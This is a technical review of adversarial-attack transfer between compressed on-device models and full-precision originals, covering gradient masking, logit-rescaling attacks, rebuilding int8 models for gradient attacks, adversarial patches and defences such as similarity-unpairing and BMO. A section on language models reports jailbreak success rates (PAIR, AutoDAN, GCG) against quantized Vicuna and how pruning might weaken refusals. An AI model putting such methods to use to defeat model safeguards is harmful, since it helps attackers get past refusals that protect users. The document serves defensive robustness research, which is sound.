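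Large logits weaken the gradient because the usual training loss first converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other, 1 − p is 0.0067, but if the lead is four times as large, at 20, 1 − p is 0.000000002. With a much larger lead, 1 − p can be too small for the computer to store, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

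Galloway and colleagues compare this to defensive distillation, an older defence that also inflated the logits and that attackers later broke. To test the explanation, they added a small learned scaling factor to the hidden layers of some binarized networks, which brought the logits back to a normal size. The table shows percent accuracy on handwritten digits for networks with 256 first-layer filters. The attack budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they trained a small substitute network on the target's answers and ran FGSM on the substitute.

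| Target | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
| Binarized | 78 | 39 |
| Binarized, with scaling factor | 16 | 54 |

The binarized network looked robust to a direct attack, but one scaling factor removed all of that robustness. The last column shows gradient masking even without the scaling factor, because the white-box attack did much worse than the substitute attack on the plain binarized network. A good white-box attack should never do worse, since someone who has the target's weights can also train a substitute.

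Galloway and colleagues also describe a form of masking that scaling doesn't fix, in which the gradients change abruptly. They trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one hidden layer binarized, its slopes had sharp edges and peaks, and when they doubled the number of hidden units, the slopes were zero almost everywhere. They also varied the softmax temperature of a binarized digit classifier, which divides the logits without changing the predicted class. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 reversed the direction in which an FGSM perturbation caused an error on one digit. They saw nothing like this in full-precision networks.

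Random rounding can also mask gradients. Galloway and colleagues used it as a defence, choosing some of the binary weights at random on every forward pass. Their 64-filter network was 71 percent accurate after 100 steps of a Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 38 percent accurate after 1,000. An attacker can also average the gradient over many passes. Models on devices normally round the same way every time, so random rounding seldom matters for transfer from a phone to a server.

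### Direct attacks at 1 to 4 bits

Bernhard and colleagues attacked each of their low-precision networks directly, so the effects of rounding can be separated from those of large logits. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the same full-precision network in every row.

| Attack | What is rounded | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Weights and activations | 0 | 56 | 83 | 76 | 73 |
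| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Weights and activations | 3 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| SPSA | Weights and activations | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM | Weights and activations | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ZOO | Weights only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Weights only | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, failed on most images when the activations were rounded but never when only the weights were rounded. The same pattern appeared with house-number photographs. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the flat and steep slopes described above. A small change to one pixel either leaves every activation in its bucket, making the estimated slope zero, or moves one into another bucket, making the estimated slope very large.

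SPSA also estimates gradients, but it succeeded on almost every image at 2 to 4 bits. It moves all the pixels at once, so many activations change quantization level on each trial, and the errors tend to cancel over repeated trials. Bernhard and colleagues likewise suggest that SPSA's estimates are less affected by noise in the function. A failed ZOO attack is therefore not good evidence of robustness.

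The BIM row needs a different explanation. BIM failed only on the 1-bit network, where Carlini-Wagner and SPSA mostly succeeded. Bernhard and colleagues attribute Carlini-Wagner's success to the STE, but BIM also used it. BIM raises the usual training loss, which passes through softmax, while Carlini-Wagner and SPSA work on the logits directly. Overly large logits in the 1-bit network could therefore explain BIM's failure. Carlini-Wagner also made larger changes to single pixels, but SPSA had the same budget as BIM, so larger changes can't fully explain the difference.

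When ZOO succeeded, its changes were usually smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. On the 2-bit network, for example, the average L2 change was 0.13 for ZOO and 0.60 for Carlini-Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that ZOO estimates the gradient better where the function is smooth. A simpler explanation is that ZOO succeeded only on images that were already close to a decision boundary and so needed only a small change. Neither explanation fits the 4-bit network well, because ZOO's successful changes were larger than Carlini-Wagner's on that network, at 1.09 against 0.60.

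Rounded outputs may cause similar trouble at 8 bits. In *David and Goliath*, Square Attack did far worse when run directly on an int8 model than when run on the full-precision original and transferred to the int8 model. If the chip outputs probabilities in steps of 1/256, a drop in the model's confidence from 99.9 to 99.7 percent doesn't show in the output, so an attack that relies on such changes has no signal to guide it.

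### Rescaling the logits

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) removed nearly all the apparent robustness of binary networks by changing one number in the attack. They trained two kinds of binary network on CIFAR-10, one with only 1-bit weights and one with 1-bit weights and activations, and attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent.

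| Network | PGD, one random start | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

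The attack multiplies all the logits by a positive constant β before softmax. This leaves their order unchanged, so the model gives the same answers, but the gradient of the loss becomes

∇ₓJ = β · ψ(β) · **J**.

Here **J** is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel. The error signal ψ(β) is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The attacker needs an intermediate β, because if β is too large, the model assigns all the probability to its answer and ψ is zero, and if β is close to zero, the factor β itself makes the gradient vanish.

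One of their two methods sets β to the inverse of the Jacobian's average stretching factor (its mean singular value), and lowers it further if the model is still too certain. For the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, the average was 35, versus 8 for the full-precision network, so β was about 0.03. In the two-class case, a lead of 100 would shrink to about 2.8, and 1 − p would rise from practically zero to 0.06. The rescaling adds little computation, increasing FGSM's time per image from 0.015 to 0.016 seconds.

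To measure how often the gradient vanished, Gupta and Ajanthan also computed the length of the vector of gradient signs for 500 images. This length is about 55 when none of the 3,072 entries is zero. It averaged 43.9 for the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, so between 21 and 37 percent of the entries were exactly zero. Rescaling brought the average back to the maximum. Changing the step size could not have done this, because a larger step multiplied by zero is still zero. Tuning the step size never reduced the binary networks' accuracy under PGD to zero.

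Vanishing gradients don't fully explain the effect of rescaling. The ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights and activations had almost no zero entries in its gradients, but rescaling lowered its accuracy from 8.57 to 0.03 percent. With ten classes, β also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. When the logits are large, the wrong class with the highest logit contributes nearly all of it, and that may not be the easiest class for the attack to reach.

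The success of rescaling also changes how to read Khalil and colleagues' results. Gupta and Ajanthan followed the earlier experiments in training a binarized digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 units, and compared their rescaled PGD attack with IProp. Rescaled PGD changed the network's answer more often at every budget. The STE's gradients are biased, but in this network they were good enough once the attack rescaled the logits.

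#### Weight-only networks

The two studies differ on binary weights. Bernhard and colleagues found no gradient masking in a network with 1-bit weights and ordinary activations, where BIM reduced accuracy to 7 percent. Gupta and Ajanthan found masking in all five designs they tried on CIFAR-10, where PGD reduced accuracy to between 9 and 47 percent.

A likely reason is that Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan rounded every layer. A full-precision last layer can learn small weights, which keep the logits small. This explanation fits Gupta and Ajanthan's own ImageNet experiments, where the binary networks kept the first and last layers in floating point and had a scaling factor for each layer. Ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks fooled those networks every time. Int8 models also have a scale for each set of weights, so their logits should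 stay close to the original model's. Gupta and Ajanthan expect their attack to help against networks with several bits too, but they tested only binary ones.

### Rewriting an int8 model as an ordinary network

An int8 model's arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic on rounded numbers. For one unit, the chip computes

y = s_w · s_x · Σᵢ (q_{w,i} − z_w)(q_{x,i} − z_x),

where q stands for the stored integers, s for the scales and z for the zero-points of the weights (w) and the inputs (x). Multiplying each bracket by its scale gives back a real number, so the sum is the same one that a floating-point unit with rounded weights and inputs would compute. The chip rounds again only when it passes the result to the next layer.

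Anyone who has the file can therefore rebuild the model in standard training software by converting every weight to s · (q − z), copying the weights into a network of the same design, and clipping each layer's activations to the range that its scale and zero-point allow. If they leave out the rounding of activations, the rebuilt network has exact gradients and doesn't need the STE. To match the chip more closely, they can restore the rounding and use the STE.

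Gradient masking in an int8 model often comes from the software used to run or attack it. Software that runs models on phones is built for inference and often can't compute gradients. An evaluator may therefore try ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, or use an attack library that differentiates the rounding literally and gets zeros. Both methods will make the model look robust, but an attacker could avoid the problem by converting the file to a format that supports gradients, which takes about an afternoon.

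Rehman and Shafique looked for gradient masking in their simulated int8 models and found none. Direct attacks on these models were slightly stronger than attacks transferred from the full-precision originals, as expected without masking. PGD was also at least as strong as FGSM at every budget, which suggests that the gradients weren't misdirecting its extra steps.

A low cosine similarity between the gradients of an 8-bit model and those of a full-precision model is a reason to suspect the measurement or the training. Rehman and Shafique measured 0.998 at 8 bits, but *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), which studied attacks that cover part of an image with a patch, reports 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits. A cosine of 0.28 is an angle of 74 degrees, and rounding weights to 8 bits shouldn't turn a gradient that far. Training the two models separately could, and so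 could a faulty conversion, which was the most likely reason for the cosine of 0.00 in *David and Goliath*.

The conversion is no longer accurate at very low precision. Leaving out the rounding changes each 8-bit activation by at most half of a very small step, but in a network whose activations are all −1 or 1, it produces a different function, as Khalil and colleagues' plots show. An attacker can still get gradients from the smooth version but needs to check every adversarial input on the real network.

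### Effects on a transfer test

Gradient masking in the surrogate distorts a transfer test because the attack may have little or no gradient to follow. When the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM returns the clean image, and PGD returns the clean image plus the random noise it started with. The full-precision model will classify most of these images correctly, and an evaluator who doesn't look at them will record a failed transfer.

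The server's low error rate is then only a loose lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a rescaled attack might fool the phone's model on far more images. The share of successful inputs that transfer can also mislead, since the few that fool a masked model are probably the easiest cases.

Overcoming gradient masking doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. SPSA got past the masking in Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network, but most of the inputs it found there failed on the full-precision model. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack would be a good way to repeat that test with gradients, but they tested its inputs only on the networks used to generate them.

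Gradient masking doesn't protect a quantized model against inputs crafted on the full-precision original, because the attacker never uses the quantized model's gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that such attacks often have a higher success rate against quantized models than against dense ones, but it doesn't measure this. At 8 bits, the best evidence is that the two are about equally easy to fool.

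### Tests for masking

Evaluators usually look for three signs of masking: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images, and a larger budget doesn't lower accuracy. A masked network doesn't always show these signs.

Gupta and Ajanthan's quantized ResNet-18 showed mixed evidence of gradient masking. Extra PGD steps barely strengthened the attack, and inputs crafted on a full-precision network of the same design did more damage than direct attacks, which both suggest masking. But larger perturbation budgets lowered accuracy as they would on an ordinary network. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this drop to PGD's random first step, which moves the image even where there is no gradient.

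Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a range of defences on CIFAR-10, none of them quantized. One of them, a network trained with Feature Scatter, passed most of the checks. PGD with no budget limit reduced its accuracy to zero, and SPSA at 8/255 left it at 67.0 percent, only slightly below the 67.5 percent under PGD. AutoAttack still cut accuracy to 39 percent, so a network that passes the usual checks may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

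Testing with an unlimited attack budget does reveal some cases of gradient masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-read ballots, one ResNet-20 stayed 16 percent accurate even when the momentum iterative method (MIM) could change every pixel to any value. The networks in that study weren't quantized, so masking found in a compressed model may already have been present in the original.

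#### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes also proposes measures that give a number rather than a yes or no. The two that worked best compare the directions of perturbations. One is the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce for the same image, which is high if the first gradient already points towards a good attack. The other, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine between PGD's perturbations after consecutive steps, which is low if the attack keeps changing direction.

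| ResNet or WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | Cosine of FGSM and PGD, 8/255 | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD inputs, 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Trained on FGSM inputs, 16/255 (masked) | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The network trained on FGSM inputs is a clear case of gradient masking. It was 77 percent accurate under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5 percent at 16/255, so doubling the perturbation budget made the attack less effective, while PGD reduced accuracy to zero at both. But the ordinary network scored just as low on both measures, although PGD fooled it every time. Its low scores came from a very curved loss surface, so Gomes recommends a baseline for each architecture.

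Most models on devices have had ordinary training, so a low score alone doesn't show whether rounding caused it. The natural baseline for a quantized copy is its full-precision original. If both score 0.06, the rounding has probably had little effect. If the copy scores clearly lower than the original, that would be a reason to distrust the copy's gradients.

#### Checks before trusting a low transfer rate

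1. Look at the size of the perturbations and count the gradient entries that are exactly zero. If many images come back unchanged, fix the attack before measuring transfer.
2. Report the surrogate's accuracy under attack beside the target's. The attack should bring the surrogate about as low as the same attack brings the full-precision model when run on it directly.
3. Repeat the attack with a loss based on the logits, or with the logits multiplied by several values of β. A large improvement means that softmax was hiding the gradient.
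4. Add steps and random starts, then remove the budget limit. Accuracy on the surrogate should fall to zero.
5. Craft inputs on the full-precision model and try them on the surrogate. If they do more damage than the direct attack, the surrogate's gradients are masked.
6. Run SPSA as the gradient-free comparison. ZOO can fail because of rounded activations even where the model is easy to fool.
7. For an int8 model, rebuild it in floating point, confirm on a few thousand inputs that the two versions give the same answers, and attack the rebuilt version. Then confirm that the results also fool the real int8 model before trying them on the server's.

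## Do the findings extend beyond small image classifiers?

Rounding to 8 bits also has little effect on transfer in large convolutional networks. There is less evidence on vision transformers, adversarial patches and language models, and it is less consistent. Most of it comes from attacks crafted on the full-precision model, so it is more relevant to the risk to a compressed model on a device than to the risk to a full-precision model on a server.

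### Convolutional networks on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hong and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found high transfer from compressed classifiers to full-precision ones of the same design. Hao and colleagues found much lower transfer from their retrained int8 models. The momentum used in Yang and colleagues' attack doesn't explain the gap. When Hao and colleagues added momentum to PGD, the attack fooled the int8 model but not the full-precision one on 39.4 percent of images on average, compared with 40.6 percent for plain PGD.

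Yang and colleagues also attacked compressed targets with adversarial inputs made on surrogates of a different architecture. They made the targets with QDrop, a post-training quantization (PTQ) method, so the targets were derived models. The table shows success rates in percent against ResNet-50, with full-precision surrogates and a budget of 16/255. FIA, SSA and Admix are attacks designed to transfer well.

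| Attack and surrogate | 32-bit target | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, ResNet-34 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| FIA, ResNet-34 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| SSA, ResNet-34 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| MIM, VGG-16 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 76.3 |
| Admix, ResNet-34 | 85.4 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 67.5 |

In ten of the twelve pairings of six attacks with two surrogates, the rates for the 32-bit and 8-bit targets differed by less than 2 points. Rounding to 8 bits therefore gave the target almost no protection against attacks built on another model. The higher rates at 2 bits may partly reflect errors that a 2-bit network makes without any attack.

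Admix's success fell by 30 points at 8 bits when the surrogate was ResNet-34, but not when it was VGG-16. No other attack showed such a drop, so the low Admix figures may be a mistake. These figures also account for the 31.1-point gain that the paper's abstract claims for quantization aware attack (QAA) against quantized targets. Admix averaged 63.9 percent without QAA and 95.0 percent with it.

Gradient alignment explains little of QAA's advantage on ImageNet. Averaged over 16 targets, the gradient cosine was 0.118 for the 32-bit ResNet-34 surrogate and 0.125 for the QAA version, yet QAA raised MIM's average success against ordinary full-precision networks from 58 to 79 percent. QAA changed the loss surface much more. Yang and colleagues measured how sharply the surrogate's loss could fall when they moved an adversarial input very slightly, and QAA lowered this score from 71.8 to 27.5. This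 fits the earlier finding that smooth surrogates transfer better, but flatness can't be the whole explanation, because a plain 2-bit surrogate scored 25.6 and still transferred less well than QAA.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and uses attention to set how much each square influences the others. *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (Parekh, Shukla and Shah, 2022) tested transfer in both directions between DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and int8 copies made from its weights. Quantization reduced the largest of three versions from 331 to 89 megabytes.

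Parekh and colleagues report that attacks transferred better from the quantized models to the originals than the other way around. But their three attacks were much weaker than PGD. One rotated and shifted the image, and the other two added random noise until the model made a mistake. They chose these attacks because PyTorch, the software they used, couldn't compute gradients for the int8 models. Rebuilding those models in floating point would have allowed a gradient attack.

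Their explanation for the asymmetry also conflicts with another of their results. They suggest the quantized models were more robust, so an attack had to be stronger to fool them and then transferred more easily. Yet they also report that the quantized models were more vulnerable than the originals. If less noise was enough to fool the quantized models, attacks that stopped adding noise at that point should have transferred worse.

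The same study tested universal perturbations on "pruned" transformers, which discard unimportant tokens while processing an image rather than removing weights. Perturbations made on the original model transferred well to models that kept 50 to 70 percent of the tokens, and less well to models that kept fewer. Because token pruning differs from weight or filter pruning, these results can't confirm the pruning results from convolutional networks.

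### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch changes only a small area of an image, but the attacker can change that area as much as they like. Unlike the slight changes in most transfer studies, a patch can be plainly visible, and an attacker may be able to print it and put it in front of a camera.

In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks in Quantized Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) crafted patches on 32-bit classifiers and tested them on quantized versions. Their 2025 paper, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, repeats many of these measurements and adds others. Neither paper reports transfer from a quantized model to its 32-bit original.

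The table gives success rates in percent for LAVAN, which trains one patch on many images and positions. On CIFAR-10 the patch was 6 by 6 pixels and covered 3.5 percent of the image. The PTQ models were derived from the 32-bit originals, but it is unclear whether the quantization-aware training (QAT) models also started from those weights.

| Target | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
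| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, QAT | 87.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet, QAT | 98.1 | – | 60.0 | 52.3 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, QAT | 89.1 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| Swin-S transformer, ImageNet, PTQ | 91.8 | 62.1 | – | – |
| DeiT-B transformer, ImageNet, PTQ | 93.6 | 64.8 | – | – |

At 2 bits, LAVAN's success rate stayed above 70 percent on CIFAR-10 but fell to between 50 and 66 percent on ImageNet, so the claim in both papers that success stayed above 70 percent doesn't hold for both datasets. The ImageNet results also don't support the papers' argument that patches survive quantization better than pixel-level attacks do. Yang and colleagues' pixel-level inputs from a 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled its 4-bit and 2-bit versions more than three-quarters of the time, well above the patch results for the same architecture.

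The drop at 8 bits is also suspiciously uniform. Guesmi and colleagues tested Swin-S and DeiT-B, each with two methods of choosing the rounding range, and Inception-v3 with QAT. LAVAN's success fell by between 28.6 and 29.7 points in all five cases. Rounding would be unlikely to cause almost the same drop in three different networks with two kinds of quantization. Some shared feature of the test, such as how the researchers prepared images for the quantized models, could be responsible.

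#### Patches without a shared original

Adversarial patches can transfer to quantized models that aren't closely related to the model they were crafted on. On CIFAR-10, LAVAN patches crafted on the 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled its 2-bit version 74.2 percent of the time, a 2-bit ResNet-56 75.2 percent of the time, and a 2-bit VGG-19, which has a quite different design, 70.2 percent of the time. High transfer to a quantized copy is therefore weak evidence that the copy inherited a particular vulnerability from its original.

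Targeted patches gave less regular results. Guesmi and colleagues trained patches to make every CIFAR-10 image look like one chosen class and averaged the results over ten random placements. A patch from the 32-bit ResNet-20 succeeded 84.7 percent of the time on that network, 49.6 percent at 8 bits and 65.3 percent at 5 bits. Patches from ResNet-56 succeeded 22.5 percent of the time against the full-precision ResNet-20 and 43.3 percent against the 8-bit one. If rounding error explained these results, the 8-bit networks should behave more like the 32-bit networks than the 5-bit ones do. Differences in training are a more likely cause, and averaging over placements wouldn't remove their effect.

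#### Why patches transfer

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to gradient alignment, which they found was higher for patches than for pixel-level attacks. But the patches transferred far better than one would expect from their gradient cosine similarity of 0.28 at 8 bits.

The size of the change is a simpler explanation. The first-order account assumes a small step, whereas a patch can turn a black pixel white. Guesmi and colleagues' images of the first three layers show strong activity at the patch's location at every bit width, as one would expect if the signal is much larger than the rounding steps. Rotating the patch by 30 degrees lowered success against the 8-bit ResNet-56 only from 83.2 to 80.7 percent, while enlarging it to 12 pixels square raised success to 90.1 percent.

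The 2025 paper's pixel-level tests fit the view that retraining matters more than rounding. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 3 percent for the full-precision network, 8 percent for the PTQ version and 53 percent for the QAT version. If the two quantized versions had the same bit width, low precision alone can't explain the gap between them.

Changing precision at random also did little to stop patches. With *Double-Win Quant*'s method, LAVAN still succeeded 82 percent of the time against an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. Training on patches at randomly chosen precisions cut that rate to 24 percent. However, the 2025 paper's results conflict on how bit width affects this defence. In its main CIFAR-10 results, the attack's success rate falls from 28.5 percent at 32 bits to 19.3 percent at 2 bits, but in a test of the defence's components it rises from 24.8 to 31.3 percent.

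### Object detectors

Neither patch paper tests a detector, which must find objects as well as name them. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested 280 patches on 28 detectors and found that patches made on larger models transferred better than those made on smaller ones. That comparison concerns model size, not quantization or pruning. An int8 copy has the same number of layers and filters as its original, so the result doesn't imply that the copy would be a poor surrogate. The nearest evidence on quantized detectors is *Spear*'s direct attacks on Mask R-CNN, which don't measure ordinary transfer to the full-precision model.

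### Language models

Attacks on language models usually aim to get the model to answer a harmful request it should refuse, rather than to produce a wrong label. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on the change to each pixel, and researchers must judge whether an answer really complies.

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) measured how attacks transfer from Vicuna 13B, an open language model, to two quantized versions of it. The tests used 56 requests, covering seven topics at eight levels of harm. The quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, round the weights of a trained model, usually to 4 bits. (The paper classifies AWQ as quantization-aware training, but it is a post-training method.) The rates below are percentages of requests for which human reviewers judged the attack successful. PAIR uses a second language model to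 rewrite the request, while AutoDAN and GCG search automatically for effective wording.

| Method | Original | AWQ, attacked directly | AWQ, text from original | GPTQ, text from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.9 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 39.3 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 66.1 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

The AWQ model complied with more plain requests than the original but resisted the three automated attacks better. These results measure direct robustness. Comparing the second and third columns of numbers isolates transfer, because the target stays the same. When the attack text came from the original model, PAIR lost about 20 points, AutoDAN 21 and GCG 23.

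The loss looks larger after accounting for requests that the AWQ model would have answered anyway. Transferred PAIR text raised compliance by 21.5 points over the plain request, about half the 41.1 points that a direct PAIR attack achieved. AutoDAN also kept about half its effect. Transferred GCG text did no better than the plain request.

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization makes a model more robust to transferred attacks. Their results are consistent with that, but the study has no control, such as a separately fine-tuned full-precision Vicuna, for how specific the attack text is to one model. PAIR also makes up to 25 attempts per request. If the model's answers vary between runs, some of the text may have succeeded by luck and would do worse on a second try, even against the original model.

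The results also depend on how success is measured. When a GPT model judged the answers, GCG text from the original model got full compliance from the AWQ model on 62.5 percent of requests, compared with 26.8 percent for the direct attack. Human reviewers had found that the direct attack got full compliance more often. With only 56 requests, a rate near 50 percent has a sampling error of almost 7 points, so the differences between AWQ and GPTQ are too small to interpret.

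*Securing LLMs in the Wild*, by Huang and colleagues, claims that transferred attacks often do better against quantized models. The human ratings run counter to this for all three automated attacks, but they come from a single model and don't rule out the claim for others.

#### From the compressed language model to the original

*HarmLevelBench* does not test whether text crafted on a quantized model also works on the original, so it doesn't show whether someone could use a language model on a phone to prepare attacks on the server's version. The near-complete transfer between 8-bit and full-precision image classifiers is a poor guide here, because the language models it tested probably had coarser weights and the attacks on them had no comparable budget.

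Pruning could weaken transfer from the pruned model to the original. Huang and colleagues argue that a model's refusals may depend on a small set of weights, which pruning can remove while leaving the model's general ability intact. If so, some text would succeed on the pruned model only because pruning had weakened its refusals, and would fail on the original. Text that also overcame the remaining refusals would be more useful to an attacker. Testing this would require running plain requests on both models as a baseline, then trying text crafted on the pruned model against the original.

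## Can a vendor make a compressed model a poorer guide to the full one?

A vendor can weaken attacks that transfer from a device model to a server model, but this usually lowers accuracy by a few points. It is less clear how well this works against an attacker who knows about the defence, because the papers that propose such defences mostly test them with standard attacks.

Hong and colleagues ask only that publishing the device model doesn't make the server easier to attack, so the defence doesn't need to make either model robust. An attacker could always train a surrogate from scratch, and on CIFAR-10 a separately trained ResNet50 had a relative fooling rate of 0.66 with PGD. If the device model scores lower than that, an attacker gains little from extracting it. Lowering its score further gives the vendor no extra protection, because the attacker will use the better surrogate.

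### Training the device model away from the original

Hong and colleagues' defence, similarity-unpairing, fine-tunes the device model to give correct answers while its gradients point in different directions from the server model's. With f as the server model and f′ as the device model, the training minimises the average over images of

L(f′(x), y) + λ · cos(∇ₓL(f(x), y), ∇ₓL(f′(x), y)).

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the device model accurate. The second term grows as the two gradients align, and λ sets its weight. The server model doesn't change. Hong and colleagues also tried penalising similarity between the models' raw class scores, or between their activations just before the final layer.

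They first tested the idea on an uncompressed copy of ResNet50, which they fine-tuned for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a tenth of the original training. The middle columns give the relative fooling rate against the server model. The last column gives the success rate of the query attack that uses the copy's gradient as a first guess.

| Penalty on similarity of | λ | Accuracy of copy | FGSM | PGD | Query attack |
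|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 92% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Activations | 1 | 91% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Class scores | 0.1 | 91% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Input gradients | 1 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Input gradients | 10 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.86 | 97% |

Penalising gradient similarity worked far better than the alternatives, but only with the right λ. At λ = 10, the compressed model lost 20 points of accuracy and PGD attacks transferred almost as well as before.

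The 15 percent success rate is lower than the 28 percent that the query attack achieved without a surrogate. The copy's gradient therefore made the attack less successful, and an attacker who noticed this would stop using it. An attacker might also find a way around the defence. The penalty applies to gradients at the training images, so the two models may still share weaknesses that an attack could find from a different starting point. The cosine can also fall below zero, and stepping against the copy's gradient would then raise the server's loss. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could defeat their defence.

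#### Combining it with compression

Compressing first and fine-tuning afterwards worked best for Hong and colleagues' 8-bit models. The table shows the results of that order, before and after fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model first and then rounded it to 8 bits, its accuracy fell to 68 percent, and doing both at once gave 47 percent. They found it extremely difficult to get different gradients from the same weights at 32 and 8 bits, which makes sense if 8-bit rounding barely changes the gradient's direction.

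| Device model | Accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 91% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.31 | 14 → 1,132 |
| CIFAR-10, half pruned | 88% → 91% | 0.89 → 0.31 | 1.00 → 0.46 | 20 → 881 |
| ImageNet, 8-bit | 76% → 73% | 1.00 → 0.43 | 1.00 → 0.91 | 13 → 240 |
| ImageNet, half pruned | 73% → 74% | 0.97 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 12 → 64 |

On CIFAR-10, the defence met its goal, since both defended copies were worse surrogates than a separately trained ResNet50. It did not meet its goal on ImageNet, where the defended copies scored 0.91 and 0.99 with PGD, compared with 0.74 for a separately trained network. A longer run of 25 passes lowered the PGD rate only to about 0.9. Hong and colleagues believe other training settings, such as a higher learning rate, would lower it further.

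The defence can also increase vulnerability when the device model is a smaller network trained on the server model's outputs. For one such network, a ResNet18, fine-tuning afterwards cut the PGD rate from 0.70 to 0.37 and accuracy from 88 to 84 percent, but adding the penalty during the original training raised the PGD rate to 0.85. The paper's claim that the defence reduces vulnerability under all three strategies is therefore wrong for this network.

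A vendor could instead use adversarial training on the device model alone. PGD attacks built on such models transferred to an ordinary server model at rates of 0.22 to 0.42, but the device models were only 75 to 83 percent accurate, compared with 92 percent for the server. Similarity-unpairing lowers accuracy less, by at most 3 points in the 8-bit and pruned models above, and takes about a tenth of the original training. Hong and colleagues tested it against nothing harder than ten-step PGD and the query attack, and they adapted neither to the defence. They also don't know whether an attacker could combine several versions of a device model released over time. The defence comes too late for a vendor that has already published an ordinary compressed copy.

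### A different model on every device

Similarity-unpairing does not stop an attack developed on one phone from working on others, because every phone still gets the same model. *Mind Your Boundaries* addresses this with boundary-aware model obfuscation (BMO), which adds different random noise to each device's copy.

BMO treats the weights feeding each unit as an arrow with a length and a direction, and it changes only the direction. For example, weights of 3 and 4 give an arrow with length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). BMO adds noise to the largest entries of the direction, so 0.8 might become 1.0. It then rescales the direction to length 1, giving (0.51, 0.86), and multiplies by the original length to get new weights of 2.57 and 4.29. α controls the size of the noise relative to the spread of the layer's direction entries. The vendor does this once per copy, without retraining.

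The idea is that the lengths matter most for ordinary accuracy and the directions for the shape of the decision boundary. An experiment partly supports this. Adding noise to the directions blocked 45 percent of attacks on average, compared with 13 percent for noise in the lengths, but it also reduced accuracy more, by up to 6.6 points compared with about 2.

BMO protects both the other devices and the server when the attacker has extracted a model from one device. It is much less effective at protecting the devices when the attacker has the original model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that BMO blocked.

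| Model the attacker has | Target | α = 0.6 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device's model | Other devices' models | 76.0 | 89.3 |
| One device's model | Original model | 64.6 | 91.6 |
| Original model | Devices' models | – | 46.0 |

At α = 1.0, attacks crafted on the original model succeeded far more often against a device's model than attacks in the other direction. This is probably because the noise gives the device's model a rougher loss surface, which would make it a poor surrogate.

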